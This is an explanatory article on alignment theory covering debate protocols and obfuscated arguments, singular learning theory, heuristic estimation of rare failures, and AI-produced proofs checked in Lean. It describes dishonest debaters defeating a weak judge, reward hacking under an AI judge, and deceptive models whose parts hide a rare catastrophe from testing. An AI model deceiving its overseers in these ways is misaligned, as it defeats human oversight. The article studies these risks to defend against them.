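2. Alice breaks her case into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
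3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, human judgement settles what remains.

Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger. Until the last round, the error is the difference between the probability Bob earlier gave a claim and the probability his new estimates imply. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in a lie wins back more than she lost to his earlier lies.

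Under these rules Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the simplified case where all the steps of the 100-step argument come up at the same time, Bob says that each step is 99% likely to be true, but that exactly one is false and so the conclusion fails. Alice can profit only by naming a step for which 99% is wrong, and she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

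But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument, and an honest Alice then gains only 0.01 each time for being right. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that can survive the failure of a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most some small chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ times that bound.

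They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can guarantee that the conclusion fails. When ρ is small, Bob can deny a true conclusion only by being badly wrong about some subclaim, and Alice can collect a large reward for pointing out the error.

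The main theorem has two halves, and both involve ρ and the number of rounds, d:

- **An honest prover does well.** Suppose that Alice can correctly answer every sub-question in her argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that it satisfies the condition on ρ. Then on all but a small share of questions her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- **A dishonest prover does badly.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, needing not too much more computation than she does, who holds her average payoff to the share of questions that she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term.

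With ρ at 2 and five rounds, Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/64 if she is always right, and at most 1/128 plus the error term if she is right half the time. Halving the error term requires giving Bob about four times as much computing power. So if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can, Alice's best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly.

The result requires Alice to be able to answer every sub-question. If she can do so only through a fragile argument, the protocol rejects her true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard that as the safe way to fail, and the half of the theorem that protects against a dishonest Alice does not require stability. Because long mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use estimates for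 the rest.

Bob also has to keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims, so the computation he needs includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. With eight per round, the bound allows this factor to be about 17 million. This is why the theorem needs Alice to present a few subclaims at a time rather than 100. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. It constructs him by starting with blind guesses and correcting them wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, which requires already knowing the truth.

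The original main theorem contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given others) where it needed the overall chance that each subclaim is true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired the theorem and became coauthors on the corrected version, dated July 2026. A complete machine-checked proof would have exposed the error earlier. Even with the repair, Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments, and the paper claims only to mitigate them.

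In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read very little of a debate. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million logical operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to locate the step and three to check it. But this model again assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always find the faulty step, so it doesn't address obfuscation.

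### From a theorem about a game to a guarantee about training

All these theorems describe what happens when debaters play well. An asymptotic guarantee of the kind Resolution wants would also have to show that enough training makes them play well. It would then apply to systems far stronger than today's, because it wouldn't depend on how capable the newest model is. But enough training might require more data or computing power than anyone will ever have. Prover-estimator debate has an advantage here, because its theorem shows how the required resources grow as the permitted error shrinks.

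UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from May 2025, argues that besides a solution to obfuscated arguments, such a guarantee would need assurance that training explores enough strategies to find the good ones, and reliable human judgements at the bottom of each debate. Together these would mean that training rewards the right behaviour. The sketch argues that if training then continued during use, a model's actual behaviour would stay acceptable in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster. The argument does not cover high-stakes settings, in which superintelligence would also act.

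Experiments with language models have begun to test parts of this, though they cannot establish that the assumptions hold for much stronger networks. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with another model as judge. When they trained a single model to earn high ratings from the judge, the ratings kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, much as Irving's Go example would suggest. Training by debate could reduce the problem.

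Results for prover-estimator debate are less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the method's first end-to-end test with language models. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues reasoned from their theorem that debate should work above some threshold of judging ability, and wondered whether people are above it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped specifically when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability. This agrees with the prediction only qualitatively, since the theorem gives no figure for the threshold, and the judge was a weak language model rather than a person. Still, the theorists described this feature of AI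 debate years before anyone could look for it.

### What theory and experiments each supplied

The 2018 theorem gave researchers a reason to think that a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system, and it took little effort to prove. But it assumed unlimited computing power, which hid the main difficulty. Irving and others had noted in principle that good play might be too hard for real debaters. In Barnes's experiments on physics questions, dishonest debaters using ordinary language could often exploit this difficulty with arguments that seemed hard to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano thought this hinted that the trick might be fairly general. Barnes found the trick by quickly fixing one flaw after another until she reached one she could not fix.

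A partial remedy came from theorists rather than from further experiments of that kind. They changed who has to find the flaw and worked out which arguments are robust enough for the change to help. They also used the remedy to advise experimenters, for example to give the two debaters different roles and to reward the prover for predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

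The theoretical steps were slow. Researchers found the obstacle about two years after the original theorem, the partial remedy took roughly another five years, and the correction appeared a year after that. Anthropic needed about six months in 2025 to make its models behave much better in its audits, but its researchers could see the bad behaviour and measure whether a remedy had worked. Irving says that laboratories are not working on obstacles like obfuscated arguments, partly because these obstacles do not yet appear in models at the current scale.

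This record gives the first premise some support. Researchers used theory and a well-chosen experiment with people to identify a specific way supervision of a superintelligence could fail, before any AI system was strong enough to fail that way. The warning will have been right if stronger models start to win debates with arguments whose flaws no opponent can locate. But stronger models may be able to reliably find the flaws in each other's long arguments, in which case the theorists will have spent years on a problem that mattered less than they thought.

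## From simplified mathematical models to real neural networks

Resolution hopes to move real training closer to its theorems' assumptions. For example, if a theorem assumes that training explores enough strategies to find the good ones, a developer could spend more computing power on exploration. Resolution does not plan to prove that training a neural network produces debaters who play as well as the debate theorems assume.

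Bringing a real network closer to a theorem's assumptions helps only if the theorem's guarantee weakens gradually as those assumptions fail. The prover-estimator theorem's guarantee weakens fairly gradually, because its error grows by a known amount. Most of the 2018 debate theorem's guarantee, however, disappears once the debaters' computing power is limited.

Two research programmes try to bring the mathematics closer to real networks. Singular learning theory, which Timaeus brought to Resolution, is about which solution a network reaches during training. The heuristic arguments of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are about what a trained network will do.

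### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which is the average error per training example. In neural networks, many settings of the parameters produce exactly the same behaviour, whereas classical statistics often assumes that every setting produces different behaviour. Mathematicians call models with this redundancy singular. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory of these models with students and collaborators over about 20 years, as Murfet explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

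The theory describes an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule. It starts by giving some credence to every setting of the parameters, and shifts its credence towards settings that fit the data. Suppose that several different solutions fit reasonably well. The learner favours the one with the lowest free energy, F, which is roughly:

F = nL + λ log n

- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the solution's loss, so nL is its total error on the data.
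- λ (lambda) is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set for the solution to keep working.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the full formula, which has further terms that matter less as n grows.

λ describes the region of nearby settings whose loss is within some small tolerance of the best. When the tolerance is halved, the region shrinks to 1/2^λ of its former size. If a network has two parameters and both must be right, λ is normally 1 and half the region remains. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which only the sum of the two parameters matters. One can then rise as the other falls, so λ is only 1/2 and about 71% of the region remains. A solution with a low λ has more slack, and in this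 sense it is simpler.

The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.2 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.1 and a λ of 60. These are their free energies, leaving out the smaller terms:

| Training examples | Simple solution | Complicated solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 286 |
| 1,000 | 269 | 514 |
| 4,200 | 923 | 921 |
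| 10,000 | 2,092 | 1,553 |

The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 4,200 examples, although that solution makes twice the error of the complicated one. At 1,000 examples, the odds favor the simple solution by more than 10^100 to 1, because they depend exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two. With more data, the learner comes to prefer the complicated solution, because total error grows in proportion to the number of examples and the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number.

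For alignment, the most important case is when two solutions have the same loss. A model that is honest and a model that is honest only when someone can check might do equally well in training, and λ would then determine which one is favoured. The formula has no built-in preference for honesty. But λ depends on the training data, so a developer who could measure it might choose data that make the dishonest solution more complicated. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

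### Experiments on small networks

Wang and Murfet tried patterning on transformers, the kind of network behind language models, that had to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that only compares counts accepts them. Networks trained on the original data got 31% of these strings right on average.

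The researchers measured how each training string affected λ for the two rules. They then added strings that should make nesting more complicated, and trained 100 new networks. All 100 learned to count, and their average score on the missing strings fell to 0.4%. Adding strings meant to make counting more complicated raised the average score to 50%.

The second intervention had the intended effect, but not in the way the theory predicted. It was supposed to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both rules, and much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory is accurate for tiny changes in the data and that their changes were too large. It is encouraging that the intervention worked despite the failed assumption, but a developer whose intervention works through a mechanism the theory didn't predict has little reason to trust its next prediction. It was also much easier to push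 networks towards the shortcut than towards the rule a developer would presumably want.

A second experiment used a language model with three million parameters. Such models form an "induction circuit", which lets them continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. When Wang and Murfet excluded the relevant words from the training score, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. When they counted those words four times, it formed sooner, and the models often had three copying components instead of the usual one or two.

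These networks learned by ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters step by step and does not follow Bayes' rule. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between ordinary training and Bayesian learning as a hypothesis with some evidence, and they count their own results as further evidence. Hoogland, commenting online as Timaeus's director, said that the theory explains essentially completely how a Bayesian learner performs on new data that resemble the training data. He added that existing work had not extended this to data of a different kind, which is where alignment is in doubt. The bracket experiment is a step toward that extension, on a task where the researchers knew both possible rules beforehand.

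### Measuring λ in large models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduced a way to estimate it by randomly nudging the parameters around their trained values and recording how much the loss rises on average. Its tests included simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) sought an independent check on such estimates, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. A solution with a low λ doesn't need precise parameters, so rounding them should not raise its loss much. The researchers limited how many values each parameter could take, and found the smallest number that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, that number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ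 (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

This suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of models large enough to be useful. But the fit leaves out some stages of training, and both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate somewhat even if nothing else connected them. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to how researchers set up the procedure and probably differ from the true values.

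Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran an outside test on a Pythia model with one billion parameters. They identified the components that match brackets by interfering with components and seeing what changed. Then they followed all 144 components through 154 stages of training to see whether the loss became more sensitive to a component's parameters as that component came to matter more. The median correlation was 0.51, but much of that came from a trend across the whole model. They measured sensitivity by the ordinary steepness of the loss, which researchers can calculate without singular learning theory. Other measurements, including one closer to λ, did distinguish individual components.

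They also criticise the usual way of estimating λ at this scale. With standard settings, the random nudges move each parameter by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. When the nudges are small enough to leave the predictions unchanged, the estimate reflects only the assumptions the researcher put in. If this is right, the published numbers for large models describe a much wider region than the one in the definition of λ. These numbers could still be useful, as the compression results suggest, but the theorems about λ would not explain why.

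In its review of 2024, Timaeus acknowledged that it had not shown that its techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that the resulting understanding would make anyone safer.

### Heuristic arguments and rare failures

ARC's work starts with the trained network, so it needs no theory of how training arrives at a solution. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the failure would occur about a thousand times in a billion uses. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% would take around 100 million random inputs.

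Low-probability estimation means calculating such a rate from the network's internal workings instead of waiting for the failure to occur. Suppose the catastrophe happens only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a thousand. Each condition will hold on about ten of the tester's 10,000 inputs. If the two are independent, multiplying their frequencies gives one in a million, even though the tester has never seen them together. This is a simple heuristic argument, which treats the parts of a calculation as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Unlike a proof, it gives a best estimate that new evidence can overturn.

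The natural baseline is sampling, or running the model on random inputs and counting failures. A fair comparison gives both methods the same computing power on a network small enough for researchers to find the true rate by brute force. Sampling is hard to beat when a behaviour is common. When the behaviour is as rare as one in a million, 10,000 samples will nearly always give an estimate of zero, and even a rough calculation can do better. But a method that always gave an estimate of one in a million would be exactly right in this example, so the comparison has to cover many networks and behaviours.

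The weak point in this estimate is its assumption that the two conditions are independent. If a single trigger caused both, the true rate could be one in a thousand, a thousand times the estimate. A deceptive model might well work like this, with parts that look harmless until they act together. ARC describes its aim as breaking a model into pieces that "can't conspire against you". Inspecting neurons one by one would not achieve this, because the deception would lie in how they interact. Each piece has to be simple enough to be harmless on its own and independent enough that it cannot act together with the others.

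If researchers managed this for a large network, they would avoid much of the trouble with idealised training. They would still have to define a catastrophe precisely and specify which inputs the model will receive. The estimate would also describe a network that already exists, so developers who wanted assurance before a superintelligence was finished would have to apply the method repeatedly during training and stop when the estimated risk became too high.

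### Coarse theories and Irving's toy model

Irving's comparison with steel beams, in the 80,000 Hours interview, relies on the fact that a physical theory of one scale usually doesn't need a theory of the scale below. The fine structure still matters, but only through a few measurable numbers, such as a beam's stiffness. Singular learning theory is similar in that its formula reduces billions of parameters to a loss and a λ. If alignment also depends on a few such numbers, a theorem about it could still apply after other architectures replace the transformer.

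Not everything simplifies so well. Irving, who solved the board game Pentago by computer, says that board games usually have patterns a player can sense, and beneath them a huge amount of essentially random calculation that nobody can shortcut. He trained small and medium-sized networks to predict results from his solution, and they did worse than he expected. Larger networks may find patterns that these missed, or there may be few to find. Alignment also has a difficulty that beams do not, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high reward, including any behaviour left out of the designer's theory as a negligible exception.

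Irving would most like to see a coarse theory of models that help to train themselves. Laboratories train a model on existing text, ask it to generate new data, train it on those data and repeat, perhaps asking in thousands of different ways. Irving would simplify this to pretraining followed by repeated rounds of training on self-generated data. He thinks this may capture enough of reinforcement learning that theorists do not need to add it separately.

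Such a model would have to reproduce effects that researchers have already seen. One is emergent misalignment, which occurred in the insecure code experiment. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. Irving suspects that both happen because models learn correlated bundles of traits in pretraining, so changing one trait changes the others. Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* sets out a plan to find these bundles and control them through later training, without accidentally hiding bad behaviour elsewhere in the model.

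An even cruder model than Irving's shows what a theory of this kind could offer. Suppose a share p of an AI model's answers are good. In each round, the developer collects three answers to every question, keeps a good one if at least two are good and a bad one otherwise, and trains the model to match the answers kept. The new share of good answers is 3p² − 2p³. A model that starts at 60% reaches 97% after five rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 3%. The dividing line between improvement and decline is 50%.

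But the line is at 50% only because the majority decides. If bad answers were better at persuading whoever selects the data, a model might need to start at 80%, and algebra would not reveal that. Irving suggests calibrating the theory against small trained models. Researchers could save perhaps 1,000 snapshots along many training runs and map where the runs branch towards good or bad outcomes. They could then test training methods on the map and look for signs that a branch is near. This would show whether the theory describes small models, but premise 2 again raises the question of whether the branches stay in the same places in a much larger one.

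### The objection from the history of deep learning

Many machine learning researchers doubt that any of this will matter, because deep learning has advanced through experiments, hunches and crude tricks, with explanations coming later or not at all. On this view, alignment is another machine learning problem, and people will solve it the same way. Irving similarly says that the laboratories do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of experience that experiments work, and each new success reinforces that belief.

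*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that pieces of a theory, a "mechanics" of the learning process, are already appearing. The paper points to simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can describe exactly, and to limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that reveal how ordinary ones behave. It also argues that theorists, who used to ask mainly what was mathematically possible, now try to explain and predict what real systems do, as other scientists would. These developments are a good reason to reject the claim that deep learning is beyond theory, but a weaker reason to expect a useful theory within a few years, because the exactly solvable networks are much simpler than language models.

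Irving replies that the record of success comes from systems at or below human level. He accepts that the laboratories may be right to extrapolate from it, but wants someone to work on the opposite assumption too. The history is strong evidence against expecting theorists to design a better training method from first principles. It is weaker evidence against using theory to find where an existing method will fail, because a theoretical model can be wrong about much else as long as it is right about one obstacle. The best work in singular learning theory is largely experimental.

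### The objection from the size of the theorem

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, written in 2022, Leike considered what it would take to prove the statement "this system is fully aligned". The statement has to describe the system, so for a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it would fill at least 175 gigabytes. The network accepts about 10^10,000 possible inputs, most of them random noise, and a proof would have to cover the rare cases as well as the common ones. The definition of good behaviour would be fuzzy, and might itself be a trained network with its own faults. At the time, the best verification methods could prove only that tiny changes to a picture would not fool a small image classifier.

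Leike's partial reply was that if researchers understood what every neuron did, they might be able to write a much more compact proof. Compression results like those of Urdshals and colleagues slightly support this, since a network that tolerates heavy rounding contains less information than its size suggests. However, people won't necessarily be able to understand a shorter description.

Resolution's approach avoids the size problem by proving things about a training method. A proof that a sorting program works is the same length whether the list has ten items or a billion, because the proof is about the program. Likewise, a theorem about debate doesn't need to include the debaters' parameters. The difficulty is now that the theorem must rely on an assumption about what networks learn under that method, and someone has to check that assumption in real networks.

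Agarwal (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Deciding whether a simple feedforward network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. For systems that can run any computer program, no procedure can decide this in every case. This rules out a universal test that certifies every aligned system and no others. But these results concern the worst case, and developers can choose to build systems that are unusually easy to analyse, just as programmers prove things about particular programs although no method works for all of them. Resolution also requires a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, not certainty about every input.

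### Theory's influence on frontier models so far

No method derived from alignment theory is publicly known to have changed how a laboratory trains a frontier model. According to Resolution's founding post, several nonprofits work on alignment theory, but none has yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. Some of the people behind that post had led Timaeus, so they were unlikely to underrate such work, although a new organisation has a reason to stress what older ones have not done. Laboratories keep much of their training secret, so outsiders cannot rule out an exception.

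Theorists' ideas have had more influence than their theorems. When Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing schemes in which language models would break hard questions into easier ones, an early form of the scalable oversight that the leading laboratories now use. But Irving says the laboratories adjust it by trial and error, keeping whatever works on current models, and they have no theorem that predicts which versions will fail later.

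Patterning may be the most direct way to apply a theorem to a frontier model, because it changes only the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during training. A reward model can learn a bias, such as rating answers higher because they are long, and pass it on to every model it trains. The researchers diagnose the bias, reweight the training comparisons, and retrain the reward model. Ji and colleagues note that researchers have applied methods of this family to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which is large enough for practical use.

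A laboratory would adopt this method if it removed biases more cheaply or reliably than ordinary ways of cleaning up data. Its success would not show that the theory carries over, since a method can work for reasons its inventors did not intend, as happened with Wang and Murfet's second set of bracket strings. Better evidence would be a series of predictions, made before training, of how a given change in the data will alter both λ and the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, provided the errors stay small as the models grow.

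## Automating research whose results can be checked

Resolution wants many more theorems than its 40 to 80 planned staff could prove by hand, and it expects AI systems to do much of the proving. Some of their output will be wrong, but mathematicians have an unusually good way to find the errors, because software can check a proof without relying on whoever wrote it.

### How a proof assistant works

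In Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The author then writes the two numbers as r + r and s + s, and rearranges their sum into (r + s) + (r + s), which has the required form. Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic axioms. If the author leaves out the rearrangement and Lean's automatic tools can't supply it, Lean reports a gap.

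A small program called the kernel makes the final check and rejects any proof that doesn't work, so the model that wrote the proof doesn't have to be careful or even honest. Anyone who relies on the theorem still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the formal statement. Independent programs can repeat the kernel's check, and Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. But someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to mean has to check the wording. If the author accidentally defined "even" so that every number counted as even, Lean would still accept the theorem, though it would be worthless.

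Mathematicians who referee each other's papers by hand rely partly on reputation. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has made the proof assistant Lean a career project, told Fortune (2026) in July that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler, and that a model, unlike a colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong. When a proof is checked in Lean, its author's reputation doesn't matter. Someone had just used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, and Buzzard said the result had already been checked in Lean by the time he woke up.

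### A theory loop, step by step

The earlier toy model of self-training can show how people and AI systems might divide the work. In it, the AI trains on a good answer if at least two of three answers are good, and on a bad one otherwise.

1. A person proposes a definition. Bad answers are sometimes persuasive, so let q be the chance that a single bad answer beats two good ones.
2. An AI system offers a conjecture: a model improves whenever more than half of its answers are good.
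3. Another AI system looks for a counterexample and finds one. If q is 25% and the model starts with 70% good answers, it has only 67% after one round.
4. The AI systems work out why. If p is the share of good answers, each round changes it by p(1 − p)((2 − 3q)p − 1). They now conjecture that the model improves exactly when p is above 1/(2 − 3q), which is 80% when q is 25%.
5. A second search finds that the new conjecture needs a condition. When q is one third, the dividing line reaches 100%, and from there upwards no imperfect model improves at all.
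6. An AI system proves the corrected statement, and Lean checks the proof.
7. Numerical tests compare the formula with simulated training runs. The formula describes averages, so with only a few hundred questions a model that starts just above the line will sometimes decline by bad luck.
8. The surviving result goes back to the person, who decides whether q describes anything in real training and whether to test it on small networks.

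The result is a small theorem about an obstacle to this kind of self-training. If a lone bad answer beats two good ones at least a third of the time, the training cannot improve any imperfect model. A person could do the algebra in an hour, so AI systems would help more by trying thousands of variations at once, such as five answers instead of three, or a judge that makes more mistakes on harder questions.

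Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a real run with many of the same parts. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a certain function equals zero. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Anthropic reported in August that Claude did not prove the hypothesis but did improve a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. Sumner supplied only a target and some encouragement, but the target had been stated precisely since 1859.

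### Why two filters beat one

A loop like this discards most of the ideas put into it, so its value depends on what fraction of the remaining ideas are sound. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are sound, and a test passes 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones.

| Stage | Sound ideas left | Unsound ideas left | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
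| After one test | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| After a second, independent test | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| After a second test that makes the same mistakes | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Most of the ideas that pass the first test are unsound, although the test sounds accurate, because unsound ideas outnumbered sound ones by 99 to 1 at the start. A researcher who spent a day on each idea that passed would need 108 days to find nine sound ones. If the ideas also had to pass a second, independent test, the researcher would need 18 days to find about eight. Generating more ideas does not raise the share of passing ideas that are sound. With 10,000 ideas and one test, 1,080 would pass, and 8% of those would be sound.

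Most real tests are neither fully independent nor identical. If the second test passes half of the unsound ideas that got past the first, the share of sound ideas rises only to 14%. The best argument for combining proofs with experiments, as Resolution plans to, is that they catch different errors. A proof attempt fails when a conclusion doesn't follow from its assumptions, and an experiment can fail because the assumptions don't describe real networks. Two AI reviewers with similar training are more likely to make the same mistake.

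Lean is far stricter than the test in the table, since it passes no false theorems. But a theorem can be true and irrelevant to alignment. Suppose that the 990 unsound ideas consist of 590 false claims and 400 true but irrelevant ones. Even if AI systems proved every true claim, a perfect proof check would leave 410 ideas, of which only 2.4% would be useful, a lower share than the imperfect test achieved by itself. Adding a relevance test with the same 90% and 10% rates would raise the share to 18%. The proportions are invented, but a proof checker helps most when people have already made sure that the statements are worth proving.

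### What AI has proved

In July 2025, AI's most celebrated achievement in mathematics was gold-medal scores at an olympiad for school pupils. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs. A rescaled grid has more, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians believed no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

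The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI did not give a run time in its announcement. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by hand and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Within a week, Logical Intelligence had used its own AI system to translate the argument into Lean. The translation assumed one deep theorem of number theory, so the machine check covered only the steps from that theorem to the counterexample.

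The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a clearer case of one automated process doing both the research and the checking. It concerns polynomials that take bits as inputs and have values between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies appreciably, at least one input must noticeably affect it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009, though others say 2008. They showed that it would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

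A startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof in November. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system ran a non-public Anthropic model, and the company published a complete formalisation in Lean. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how the system had a full proof on the third day and then improved it twice, with every version passing the check. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about a human attempt at a proof that turned out to be wrong. Lean removes the risk of such an error, but mathematicians still wanted to understand the new argument. Four researchers who had already proved a special case began writing a shorter account of it.

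In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about a puzzle with on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, and the hypothesis held that the time needed by any method would grow exponentially with the number of switches.

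OpenAI checked the result in Lean, but Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable", according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). OpenAI had asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to organise outside experts, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who prepared a clearer version before publication. They also planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

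Someone also had to check that the statement verified in Lean matched the paper's claim. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. That weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider then calculated that on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, even the better of the paper's two algorithms just tries every possibility. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for either algorithm to save time.

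An asymptotic guarantee for debate could be just as impractical, since Lean would accept the proof even if "enough" training meant 2^131,071 examples. A theory loop must therefore require both proofs and explicit bounds like those in the prover-estimator theorem.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

Other proofs were hard to read too. On 7 October, Aaronson (2026) wrote that OpenAI had released 372 major results the day before, some with Lean certificates, and that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards such a proof, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra for the basic claims about one component, and it assembled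 them from passages scattered through the paper.

A proof checked in Lean is enough for a mathematician who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true. Alignment researchers also need to know how quickly the conclusion weakens when an assumption fails, which a proof of the original theorem doesn't show. AI systems could help by trying to prove the theorem again with each assumption relaxed, and Lean could check those proofs too. Someone would still have to decide which relaxed assumptions resemble real training.

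The kind of result AI can produce also changed during 2026. In May, mathematicians who had examined the unit distance result told *Scientific American* ("OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet") that a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said AI systems can keep going in difficult territory for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

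That description did not last. Moshkovitz said that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new kind of code. In late November, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers must grow with their size, is exactly 9/4. One good algorithm is enough to prove an upper limit, and OpenAI had found one in October. The new proof shows that no possible algorithm does better, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier to prove than settling P versus NP. The same post mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, three months after Sumner's attempt fell short.

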